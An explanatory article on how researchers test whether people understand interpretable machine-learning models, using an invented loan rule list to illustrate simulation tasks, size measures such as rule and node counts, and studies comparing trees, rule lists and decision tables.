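# Measuring whether people understand learned models

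## What it means to comprehend a learned model

A learned model is a rule, formula or program that a computer derives from data and uses to make predictions. For example, a bank can give a learning algorithm the records of past borrowers, including who repaid, and get a procedure for approving or refusing new applicants. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, while others consist of millions of numbers. Machine-learning researchers call the short, readable ones interpretable, and many recommend them for lending, medicine and criminal justice, where someone may have to check or defend a prediction. The term implies that a person who reads the model will understand it. Experiments can show whether people do, but the results depend a good deal on the tasks the experimenter sets.

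### Models that people can read

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives one that predicts whether a person will reoffend within two years, which the paper's algorithm, CORELS, derived from criminal-justice records. The prediction is yes for men aged 18 to 20; otherwise yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; otherwise yes for anyone with more than three prior offences; otherwise no.

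A decision set is a collection of if-then rules that can be read in any order. The lack of order spares the reader some work, but it also means that two rules with opposite predictions may apply to the same case, or that no rule may apply at all, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) describe in *No silver bullet*. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) later reported that rule-based models from well-known toolkits have such defects.

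A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a prediction, so each case follows exactly one path. Any rule list can be rewritten as an equivalent tree and vice versa, as Angelino and colleagues note, although one may be much longer. A sparse linear model multiplies each of a few inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Scoring systems, which *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reviews, use whole-number weights so that a person can do the sum on paper.

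A large neural network is at the other extreme. It passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums, and an engineer can print every weight and learn almost nothing from them. Researchers call such a model a black box and often add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's behaviour produced after training. Some designs combine the two kinds of model. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) studies trees that make some predictions on their own and use a black box for the branches where they do poorly.

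### A loan rule list

A small invented example will serve for all the tests.

1. Three or more missed payments: refuse.
2. Otherwise, income of at least 40,000 and debt below 10,000: approve.
3. Otherwise, at least five years in the job: approve.
4. Otherwise: refuse.

An applicant, Ms Reed, has one missed payment, an income of 50,000, debts of 5,000 and seven years in her job. The missed-payments rule does not apply to her, but the income-and-debt rule does, so the output is "approve". The table gives one example of each kind of question that researchers have used to assess models like this one.

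| Measure | A question about the loan rule list | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Size count (a proxy measure, computed without human subjects) | How long is the list? | Few rules and conditions: here three rules, a default and four conditions |
| Forward simulation | An applicant has two missed payments, an income of 45,000, debts of 12,000 and six years in the job. What is the output? | "Approve", by the job rule |
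| Counterfactual simulation | Ms Reed's debts rise to 20,000. Does the output change? | "No": the job rule now applies |
| Learning from the model | With the list put away, can a loan officer judge who will repay? | She does better than a colleague who studied only the past records |
| Trust calibration | Over many applicants, when does the officer go along with the output? | She follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong |
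| Error detection | An applicant has no missed payments, an income of 15,000, debts of 300,000 and six years in the job. The output is "approve". Does the officer accept it? | She notices that the job rule ignores debt, and departs from the output |

The comparison with a colleague who saw only the data comes from the computer scientist Donald Michie, whose ultra-strong criterion requires a learning system to teach people what it has learned. One good result does not guarantee the others. For example, a loan officer can apply the list correctly to a thousand applicants without asking whether someone with debts of twenty times their income should get a loan.

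### Display, operation and understanding

Writers on interpretable models often fail to distinguish three claims: that one can display the model, that a person can operate it, and that a person understands it.

The weakest claim is that a model is transparent, meaning that the user can see all of its inner workings. This is a fact about what a page or screen shows. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) showed how little a full display requires. They turned a neural network with one hidden layer of three nodes into a worksheet of multiplications and additions, with one page per layer and blanks to fill in, so that people who knew only arithmetic could work through it. They did the same for a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and drew a decision tree as a flow chart, so all three models were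 fully visible.

Operating a model means working out its output for a given input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, take success at predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs as a sign that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. That inference is reasonable for a black box, because somebody who predicts it well must have picked up some pattern in its behaviour. It is weaker when the person can see a rule list, because a clerk who has never heard of credit risk can follow the four lines above and get every answer right.

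Understanding a model takes more than following its steps. The comprehension a test can measure is what a person can correctly do with the model. Even careful readers make mistakes when asked why a model gave a particular output. An easy mistake is to read straight off the list that Ms Reed gets her loan because she earns at least 40,000 and owes less than 10,000. Those two facts are not sufficient, because with three missed payments the output would be "refuse". They are not necessary either, because with one missed payment and seven years in the job, the output stays "approve" whatever she earns or owes.

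Marques-Silva and Ignatiev make this argument in general form. They count an answer as correct if it names a set of inputs that, held at their present values, fix the output, and if none of those inputs can be dropped. Ms Reed has two such answers: her missed payments with her income and debt, or her missed payments with her years in the job. Neither matches the condition printed in the rule that applied to her. The gap between the printed condition and a correct answer can grow without limit. In some decision trees, a single input settles a prediction even though the path to it runs through every input. For rule lists, even deciding whether any change to the inputs would alter the output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

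Their evidence is logical and computational. They measured redundancy in models and inferred what readers would miss. Their standard is also strict. An officer who names one input too many in her explanation fails it, even though she may still handle every applicant correctly, which might satisfy a bank. They do show that an exact record of the steps can fail to contain the reason in any form that a reader can extract.

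A model can also be hard to comprehend when its form does not suit the pattern in the data. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree that has to separate points on either side of the line y = x. An ordinary tree compares one input at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many if-then rules to express this simple idea. According to the paper, these rules are only as informative to a human as a neural network's weights. If the true pattern in lending were "refuse when debt exceeds income", a list of fixed thresholds would need many rules to approximate it (income below 20,000 and debt above 20,000, income below 25,000 and debt above 25,000, and so on), and none of them would state that debt is being compared with income.

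Many papers nonetheless infer from a model's form that people can understand it. Angelino and colleagues call their rule lists "completely interpretable" because the rules provide a reason for each prediction. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev dispute that inference. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) classes decision trees as inherently interpretable because they define rules.

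### What designers change and what experimenters measure

If a model's form does not determine whether people understand it, interpretability cannot be set or observed directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats it as a latent property. Designers can manipulate factors that may influence it, such as the number of inputs, the complexity of the model, the visibility of its workings and the layout of the screen. Experimenters can measure outcomes that it may influence, including how well people simulate the model, how closely they follow its predictions and whether they can find its faults.

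This view leads to experiments that vary what people see of a model while keeping its predictions the same. A bank could show all its loan officers the same applicants and predictions, but give only half of them, chosen at random, the printed rule list that produced the predictions. Any reliable difference in what the two groups do must then come from seeing the list. The experimenter has to report each outcome separately because the same factor can improve one outcome and have no effect on another, or make it worse, as the apartment-price experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed.

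If comprehension is a single latent property, it should push its outcomes in the same direction, much as a student's grasp of algebra raises her marks on most algebra questions. Where the outcomes move in different directions, it may be more accurate to treat comprehension as several abilities. Either way, user behaviour should determine what counts as interpretable, rather than the modeller's intuition. Users also differ in what they need. For example, a regulator wants to know why one person was turned down for a loan, while a data scientist wants to find a bug.

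### Lipton's three notions

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that "interpretability" covers several ideas, and that a claim about it means little until its author defines the term. He groups three of these ideas under "transparency", by which he means some understanding of the model's mechanism, not just a display of it.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model and requires that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton notes that "reasonable" is subjective, and that size can mean either the size of the entire model or the work that one prediction takes. A balanced tree with 1,024 endpoints needs only ten questions to reach a prediction for any one applicant, yet nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. He concludes that no model type is interpretable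 in itself, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as "three or more missed payments" does. Lipton warns that apparent meaning can mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, so it is wrong to read that weight as "the effect of vaccination".

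*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model arrives at a single solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. CORELS offers a similar guarantee for rule lists by certifying that no other list built from the same candidate rules does better on its training objective. Such a proof matters to the bank's statisticians, who must retrain the model on next year's records, but it does not help an officer explain a refusal.

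It seems a model can be simulatable without being decomposable. If the loan list used "risk index 7 above 0.3" in place of "debt below 10,000", an officer could still apply it perfectly but would have no idea what the rule meant. A widely used survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), therefore seems to oversimplify when it nests the three properties, so that a simulatable model is always decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

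Lipton supplied no test for any of these notions. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) turned two of them into survey questions with right and wrong answers. It measured simulatability with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and decomposability with questions about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts its models by Lipton's three notions, and it limits the depth of standard decision trees to ensure they are simulatable. The limit constrains the tree, but whether readers can then simulate it remains to be tested.

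### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) is about how much testing a claim needs. They first argue that people need interpretable models when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, a bank may want its lending to be fair but be unable to express fairness as a quantity to optimise, so it wants a person to judge the model's reasoning. Doshi-Velez and Kim then distinguish three levels of evaluation.

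Application-grounded evaluation has real users do a real task. Loan officers would decide actual applications with and without the rule list, and the experimenter would count the errors they caught or the unfair refusals they prevented. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. These studies are slow, and experts' time is expensive.

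Human-grounded evaluation tests people on simplified tasks. Members of the public might choose the better of two explanations, predict the output for an invented applicant, or say what would have to change to turn a refusal into an approval. This is cheaper and easier to control, but success is weaker evidence that people understand the model. Slack and colleagues call their simulation tasks a lower bound because people must be able to operate a model for it to be interpretable, but being able to operate it may not be enough. Easy questions can also fail to distinguish between models. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) showed people four short forms of a loan model and a fraud model, and asked how a given condition affected the prediction. For each form, between 92 and 100 per cent of answers were correct. People found some forms easier than others, and finance professionals mostly preferred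 a different form from AI researchers.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy measure, such as the number of rules, and shows that a new method improves it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with human subjects have validated the model type or the proxy, though they allow that it may also suit immature methods and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. For example, the claim that a five-rule list is easier to understand than a ten-rule list depends on experiments in which people did better with fewer rules.

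Such experiments are scarce. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers whose keywords concerned explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of all the papers, reported a human study. A keyword search will miss studies described in other terms, and some of the 18,254 papers may make no claim about human readers. But even if the true share were ten times as high, more than 90 per cent of the papers would lack a human test of their own.

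## Counting rules and nodes: model size as a measure of readability

Papers that don't test a model on people often report its size instead, such as its number of rules or nodes. These counts are exact and easy to compute, and they surely track readability at the extremes. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, find it hard to imagine anyone reading a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as easily as one with five. But designers usually have to choose between a list of four rules and a list of eight, or between a short list and a somewhat longer tree. In that range, total size is a weak guide to readability, and how much of the model a reader must work through to answer a particular question seems to matter more.

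### The usual counts

The table gives the common counts for the loan rule list. Tree counts require rewriting the list as a tree with the same conditions in the same order.

| Count | What one adds up | The loan rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | If-then lines | 3, plus the default |
| Conditions | Single comparisons, such as "debt below 10,000" | 4 |
| Conditions per rule | Comparisons within one line | 1, 2 and 1 |
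| Nodes | Questions and endpoints of a tree | 11 |
| Leaves | Endpoints only | 6 |
| Depth | Questions on the longest path | 4 |
| Non-zero coefficients | Inputs that a linear model actually uses | Does not apply |
| Conditions read for one input | Comparisons a reader makes before reaching the output | 1, 3 or 4 |

Slack and colleagues instead count the arithmetic operations needed to run a model. A catalogue of explanation metrics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) includes the explanation's file size in bytes.

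The last row of the table differs from the others because it depends on the applicant. Someone with three missed payments gets an answer after one condition. Someone whom the income-and-debt rule approves gets it after three, and everyone else after four. Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants get their answer after one condition, 50 per cent after three and 30 per cent after four. The average reader then checks 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.9 conditions. (This assumes that the reader always checks both halves of the income-and-debt rule. An officer who sees an income of 15,000 can skip the debt.)

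The counts also depend on how the model is written, so two models that give the same output in every possible case can have different sizes. The tree in the table has 11 nodes because the question about years in the job appears on two branches. Putting that question straight after the one about missed payments reduces the tree to four questions and five leaves, or nine nodes, without changing the output for any applicant.

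### Size as a penalty in training

Designers also use the counts to choose a model. A common training objective is

error + λ × size,

where the error is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong and λ is a constant that the designer sets. The algorithm looks for the model with the lowest total. CORELS, which produced the reoffending rule list, minimises an objective of this kind, with the number of rules as the size.

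The constant λ sets how much an extra rule must reduce the error rate for the algorithm to keep it. Suppose the three-rule loan list gets 15 per cent of past applicants wrong, and a fourth rule would reduce that to 14.5 per cent. With λ = 0.01, the short list scores 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.18 and the longer one 0.145 + 0.04 = 0.185, so the algorithm keeps the short list. With λ = 0.001, the scores are 0.153 and 0.149, so it keeps the fourth rule. The bank's records are not enough to determine the right value of λ, because λ stands for how much harder each extra rule makes the list for readers to use. Nor are they enough to determine which count belongs in the formula, since that also depends on readers.

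### What extra length costs a reader

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) is the most systematic attempt to answer these questions. The researchers ran six experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and recruited 150 people for each. Participants worked with decision sets that the researchers had written by hand to resemble learned ones. The decision sets were about imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Three experiments used the aliens' food preferences, and the other three used their medical treatments. Each question concerned a different alien, and an on-screen dictionary told participants, for example, which foods counted as grains.

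Each experiment varied one kind of complexity:

- *Length*: the decision set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- *New concepts*: the set used 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, each standing for a combination of inputs. Some sets gave the concept a name on a line of its own and then used the name. Others wrote the combination out wherever it was needed.
- *Repetition*: the input conditions appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

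Participants did three tasks with every version. In simulation, they read facts about an alien and chose a meal or medicine that the decision set would recommend. In verification, they saw a recommendation and judged whether it agreed with the decision set. In the counterfactual task, one of the facts changed and they said whether that would change the recommendation's correctness. Lage and colleagues measured accuracy, the time taken on correct answers, and how hard participants said the decision set was to use. The table shows their estimates for time.

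| Change to the decision set | Recipes: seconds added | Medicines: seconds added |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in the outputs | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −7.9 | −13.0 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Both results for concepts were statistically significant in recipes and in medicines. The effects of lines and terms passed the researchers' strict threshold in only one domain. That domain is recipes according to the paper's text but medicines according to the p-values in its table, so the labels are probably swapped in one of them. Repetition had no significant effect in either domain.

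On these figures, going from two lines to ten adds about nine seconds to a reader's time, and going from one concept to five adds about 24. The researchers designed the questions so that participants had to use every concept, but a reader could skim most of the extra lines. Adding concepts therefore increased the work each question required, while adding lines mainly increased the amount of text to search, so the figures don't show that a concept is inherently six times as burdensome as a line. The same distinction applies to the loan list, which has four conditions, of which an average reader checks 2.9.

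Each repetition added an estimated 0.9 or 1.9 seconds, about as much as a line, but this estimate is much less certain. The data are compatible with repetition adding no time and also with it adding more time than a line does. Lage and colleagues reasonably suggest that designers of decision sets, who have worked to reduce overlap between rules, might gain more by attending to length and new concepts, but they did not show that repetition adds no time.

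People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when concepts were written out in fewer, longer lines than when they were named and defined separately. This surprised the researchers, who had expected named concepts to save time. Named concepts were possibly slower because readers had to look at another line and then return. The 2018 experiments by Narayanan and colleagues, which used only verification, had found the same preference for one complicated line over several simple ones.

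None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, but two features of the experiment made such an effect hard to find. Longer models may therefore affect accuracy as well as speed.

First, the results describe only people who had already shown that they could do the tasks. People got three practice questions, one for each task, and a second set of three if they made a mistake. The researchers dropped everyone who failed to get a full set right, along with six people who spent more than five minutes on a question. Each experiment kept between 52 and 70 of its 150 recruits, for a total of 367 out of 900. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that this may have artificially raised accuracy. Many of the people dropped were probably clicking through for the money, but the rule would also remove anyone who tried and found decision sets confusing.

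The second is that participants were told to put accuracy first and speed second. A careful person can stay accurate on a longer decision set by taking more time, so the difficulty shows up in response times. When the researchers tried time limits and instructions to hurry in pilot studies, accuracy fell sharply. They expect that if the time per question were fixed, the effects on time would become effects on accuracy. A loan officer working to a deadline is closer to that condition.

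There is a hint of such an effect even in the published results. Going from two output terms to five lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by roughly a third in both domains, though neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding lines produced no similar drop. The task made a larger difference than any change to the decision set. Accuracy was lower on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions in all six experiments, and the difference was significant in five. In the two experiments on length, the odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of those for a simulation question, or less. A model can therefore look more or less comprehensible depending on how hard the question about it is.

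### A larger tree against a shorter list

Lage and colleagues varied size within one type of model. Designers also compare sizes across types, where counts are less well supported as a measure of readability. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained a random forest, a black box that combines many trees, to predict which patients were at high risk of diabetes. They then extracted two readable approximations of it, a decision tree with 31 nodes and a much shorter rule list.

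They gave both to 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning and asked five questions about each. Some questions called for a prediction, while others were about groups of patients, such as which smokers a hospital should help to quit if it wanted to reduce diabetes risk. The students did as well or better with the tree, and the overall difference was significant (p = 0.02).

Students' results on the two models differed most clearly on a question about the rule list's order. They had to work out that only the first three lines mattered for patients taking arthritis medication. 65 per cent got this right, compared with 91 per cent for the corresponding question about the tree. Each line in a rule list leaves out the conditions it inherits from the lines above. The third rule of the loan list reads "at least five years in the job: approve", but its full meaning is "fewer than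 three missed payments, and either income below 40,000 or debt of at least 10,000, and at least five years in the job". A tree shows those conditions as branches that the reader can follow. This takes more nodes, but the extra nodes help with this kind of question.

Bastani and colleagues repeated the comparison with a program that balances a pole on a moving cart. They asked the students three questions about a 15-node tree and three about a smaller decision set. The students again did no worse with the larger model, but this time the difference was not significant.

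Each of these comparisons is between one tree and one list or set. Testing 46 students makes it likely that other students would show the same difference on the diabetes models, but it provides little evidence about other trees and lists. The two diabetes models also contained different rules, so the researchers had to adapt each question, and they showed the tree as a diagram and the list as lines of code. A designer who picked the diabetes model with the lower count would have picked the one that people used less well, but the experiment does not show that adding nodes to a tree makes it easier to read.

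### The part of a tree that a question reaches

For decision trees, the best-supported measure again concerns the path a reader follows rather than the whole tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) put 98 survey questions to 69 respondents to learn which properties of a tree affect how well people can use it. The most important was the depth of the question, meaning the depth of the deepest leaf someone has to reach to answer it. Piltaver and colleagues note that researchers usually overlook this property.

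The same tree can be both easy and hard because questions about it differ in depth. On the six-leaf tree version of the loan list, "What happens to an applicant with five missed payments?" has a depth of one. "What happens to an applicant with no missed payments, an income of 45,000, debts of 12,000 and two years in the job?" has a depth of four. An experimenter who asks mostly shallow questions could add dozens of leaves at the bottom of the tree and find no loss of comprehension.

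The survey results also supported two new metrics. One is a weighted sum of the depths of the leaves, and the other is a weighted sum of the number of branches a reader meets on the way to each leaf. According to the paper, their advantage is that they reflect the tree's meaning as well as its structure. If the weights are the shares of cases that end at each leaf, the first metric is the average number of questions per case, like the 2.9 for the loan list. Two trees with the same number of leaves will then score differently if one settles common cases near the top.

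In 2014, the same group had criticised the older practice in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues wrote that most algorithms rely on complexity counts such as the number of leaves, despite evidence that these correspond poorly to comprehensibility. A bank that accepts the later finding would penalise average depth in training instead of total leaves, but it would still need to know what people will use the tree for. Average depth suits an officer who processes individual applicants, while an auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever refuses people with long job histories has to search all of it.

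### What a count leaves out

Freitas (2014), in *Comprehensible Classification Models*, described the drawbacks of using size as the only criterion. Size is based only on syntax, so "three or more missed payments" and the opaque "risk index 7 above 0.3" each count as one condition. Relying on size alone also implies that smaller models are always better, but some users prefer larger ones.

Freitas also discussed monotonicity constraints, which restrict the direction of an effect, as a way to make models easier to understand and accept. For example, a bank could require that more debt never turns a refusal into an approval. If the loan list said "debt above 10,000: approve", an officer would suspect a mistake or look for a hidden reason, but the list would be no longer than before, so a size penalty would be the same for both versions.

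For patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the diabetes tree of Bastani and colleagues predicts low risk if they have any of several other diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. Each diagnosis adds a single node, and anyone can follow the branch to the right output. But a physician told the researchers that these conditions have no known relationship with diabetes, and suggested that such patients were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. The patient records were consistent with this, since patients in the same group with no previous visit had a higher risk than patients with one. A hospital that read the branch literally might withdraw preventive care from people who needed it. The physician recognized the problem by using medical knowledge that a smaller tree would not have provided.

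### When training optimises the count

A loose measure of readability does limited harm when someone only reports it, but more when an algorithm searches thousands of models for the best score. The search favours models with fewer rules or nodes, even when they are no easier to understand.

Penalties on terms and penalties on lines are both meant to favour readability, but they can favour opposite models. Suppose a combination of three conditions appears twice in a decision set. Writing it out both times takes six terms, while defining it once and using its name twice takes five. A penalty on terms would favour the named version, although participants in the study by Lage and colleagues were considerably slower with named concepts. A penalty on lines would favour the written-out version, because the definition needs a line of its own.

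Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, studied how far such measures disagree. They trained 500 decision trees on each of several datasets, kept only those that were accurate enough, and ranked them by four proxies: the total number of nodes, the number of features used anywhere in the tree, the average path length, and the average number of distinct features on a path. The tree that ranked first by one proxy often ranked far lower by another. Estimating the right measure from a small sample of cases could also pick a better tree than calculating the wrong measure exactly.

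Their alternative was to put people into the objective. A size penalty has a natural reading in probability. Suppose an algorithm looks for the model M that maximises

p(data | M) × p(M),

where the first term rewards fit and the second, called the prior, expresses a preference among models before seeing the data. If the prior halves with every extra rule, then its logarithm falls by a fixed amount per rule, which is the same as subtracting a constant times the size. Lage and colleagues replaced that assumption with a measurement. They showed people a tree and a case, timed how long they took to work out the tree's prediction, and gave the tree a higher prior the faster they were.

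Timing people on all 500 trees would have been impractical, so an algorithm chose which tree to test next. It estimated the times for untested trees from their similarity to those already tested, and favoured trees whose estimated times were short or still uncertain. Machine-learning graduate students and postdocs answered eight questions on each of ten trees in turn. Seven did so for a dataset on income from the US census and nine for a dataset on poisonous mushrooms. Accuracy stayed above 85 per cent, and response times fell as the search went on.

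The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom data, and a tree with the fewest features for the census data. If that difference is real, no single count would be the right penalty for both datasets.

The evidence for it is weak. The study ran one search per dataset and had a handful of participants, and the differences in response time were not statistically significant. A pilot study on Mechanical Turk was even noisier. Participants took an average of 31.6 seconds with a tree of medium path length and 30.9 seconds with a tree of long paths, with standard errors of two to three seconds. The human measure is also narrow, because it captures speed at forward simulation but not error detection. The study gives firmer evidence that the proxies disagree, which it showed without participants.

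*Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* (2023) built a model of users' comprehension into the optimisation of trees. On a Crohn's disease dataset, it reported significant improvements in both users' understanding and classification performance.

### Interpretability as a formal property

All of this assumes that people ultimately decide whether a measure is good. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that once one has fixed what interpretability requires for a given user, how well a model meets those requirements is a formal property. Mathematics or computation can establish it without a user study.

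They start from a user who has a vocabulary of concepts and limited time, and they propose three premises:

1. The model uses each concept as the user does. If the user judges one applicant to be deeper in debt than another, the model's "debt" has to rank them in the same order.
2. The output depends only on the shared concepts. Two applicants who are alike in all of them must get the same output.
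3. The model combines the concepts in a way the user can handle. A rule with a thousand conditions would fail.

They turn each premise into a condition that certain changes must leave the model's behaviour intact, and from that they derive a quantity that is zero when the model complies. For instance, if the user can handle linear functions, the third premise becomes the requirement that

f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)],

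so that the function's value at any point is the average of its values at equal distances on either side. The function f(c) = c passes. The function f(c) = c² fails, because the average is c² + δ².

Barbiero and colleagues argue that checking whether a model satisfies a stated condition does not require human participants. They say user studies should assess the choice of premises and the way a model is displayed, and could refute a claim that people can predict a model's behaviour. They also reject sparsity, the use of few inputs or terms, as a universal requirement.

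If a bank defines a usable list as one with at most five conditions, counting settles whether the loan list qualifies. Formal checks can also reveal things a reader would miss, such as a model described as using only income and debt whose output changes with the applicant's postcode. But whether people can use the loan list depends on whether the bank's definition is sound, which counting can't establish.

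The linear condition above puts no limit on the number of terms, so even a weighted sum of two thousand concepts meets it. Barbiero and colleagues trained several small language models in which a linear layer turns 623 concepts into a prediction of the next word. They treat the third premise as satisfied because that layer is linear, but nobody could work through 623 weighted terms for each word. In another experiment, they found that a larger model's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its concepts, and they acknowledge that 500 are hard for a person to inspect. They then restricted the model to 16 concepts, which made its predictions worse.

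They could reply that a user who needs fewer terms should add a sparsity condition, which their framework allows. Someone would then have to decide whether the limit should be 5, 16 or 50 terms, for which users and in how much time. Choosing this limit is the λ problem again, and only experiments with readers can solve it.

The other difficulty is that these conditions apply to the function a model computes. The loan trees with 11 and nine nodes compute the same function, so every such condition gives them the same result. The same is true of a decision set with named concepts and a version with those concepts written out, although answer times for the two differed by 8 to 13 seconds per question in the experiments of Lage and colleagues. Barbiero and colleagues would treat that difference as a matter of display and leave it to user studies. On that view, a formal proof can show that a model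 depends on the right concepts in an approved way, but researchers still have to measure how easily a loan officer can use it.

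## Predicting what the model will output

In a forward simulation test, a person predicts what the model will output for a given input. For example, the input might be an applicant, Mr Hale, who has one missed payment, an income of 45,000, debts of 12,000 and two years in his job. He has fewer than three missed payments, so the first rule of the loan list does not apply. His income is high enough for the second rule, but that rule also requires debt below 10,000. The third rule requires five years in the job. None of the rules applies, so the model outputs the default, "refuse".

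The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong about the applicant. A participant who answers "refuse" scores a point whether or not Mr Hale would have repaid. He is a useful test case because someone who ignored the list and used common sense might well approve a man with a decent income and modest debts. An applicant with five missed payments would be less useful, because common sense and the list both lead to a refusal.

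When the outputs are categories, the score is the share of correct guesses:

accuracy = guesses that match the model's output ÷ all guesses.

If the list approves 16 of 20 applicants, a participant can score 80 per cent by answering "approve" every time. Experimenters can prevent this by choosing cases so that both outputs are equally common, which lowers the expected score for guessing to 50 per cent. They also need a mix of shallow and deep questions, because depth mattered most in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues.

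When the output is a number, the usual score is the absolute gap between the model's prediction and the person's guess of it, averaged over the cases:

gap = average of |model's prediction − person's guess|.

Suppose a model sets one customer's credit limit at 8,000 and another's at 5,000, and a participant guesses 9,500 and 4,000. The gaps are 1,500 and 1,000, so the average gap is 1,250. Each gap is an absolute value because otherwise the guess that was too high would partly cancel the one that was too low. Experimenters compare the average gaps of groups who saw different models or displays, because an average gap of 1,250 is neither good nor bad in itself.

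### Model in view, model recalled

Researchers use "forward simulation" for two quite different tests. In one, participants can see the model throughout and execute it themselves. In the other, they study the model or its outputs, then have to predict what it will output without access to it.

A participant who can see the loan list can work through Mr Hale's case line by line. A correct answer shows that she can find the relevant facts, read the conditions and follow the rules in order. A low score is more informative than a high one. Someone who cannot apply a model with the text in front of her can hardly check it, but people can follow steps correctly without understanding them. For example, a clerk who has never heard of credit risk could apply this list correctly.

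This objection is more or less serious depending on what the bank needs its staff to do. The test measures exactly the right ability if an officer only has to work out the model's outputs by hand when the computers are down. But if she has to tell Mr Hale what kept him from getting a loan, working out the outputs correctly is weak evidence that she can.

Taking the list away makes it harder to succeed by rote. To answer "refuse" a day later, the officer must remember some version of the model that she can apply to someone new. But she could still memorize four short lines and apply them as mechanically as if she were reading them. If she fails, she may have understood the list perfectly and then forgotten whether the debt limit was 10,000 or 15,000. The recall test therefore measures memory as well as comprehension. It fits jobs where people see how a model works during training and then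 rarely look at it again.

In some experiments participants never see the model's rules and have to work them out from examples. Even without written steps to follow, correct prediction and understanding don't always go together, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* They showed 200 people jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The researchers had set the classes themselves, so they knew the true rule. Each curve's class depended on whether it contained a peak or a valley, which was placed at random among other bumps of similar size that meant nothing. A heatmap highlighted the part that mattered, more accurately for some groups than for others. Participants got feedback on 20 curves and then predicted the class of 20 more, with the heatmap but without feedback.

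Participants predicted 69 per cent of the classes correctly on average when the heatmap was fully accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Individual scores ranged from near chance to high accuracy. The average fell to 54 per cent when the highlighted stretch overlapped the right one by only 70 per cent, and nobody scored above 75 per cent.

Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the AI used. Only 14 of the 51 people given the accurate heatmap named the peaks and valleys, and some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern. They may still have had some grasp of the rule, because people can use patterns they struggle to put into words. But a loan officer who can predict a model's decisions but not describe its pattern could not explain a refusal, so a bank that needs explanations has to test for them separately. Baer and colleagues treat prediction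 as one of several abilities that count as evidence of understanding, and as a minimum that an explanation should support.

### Comparing formats with the model in view

If two models can express the same decisions, experimenters can ask which format people use better. Huysmans and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, compared three. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each. In this format, the loan list looks like this:

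| Missed payments | Income at least 40,000 and debt below 10,000 | At least five years in the job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | Either | Either | Refuse |
| Fewer than three | Yes | Either | Approve |
| Fewer than three | No | Yes | Approve |
| Fewer than three | No | No | Refuse |

Participants solved a set of problems with the different formats. They answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other formats. In a vote afterwards, they also clearly preferred decision tables for ease of use.

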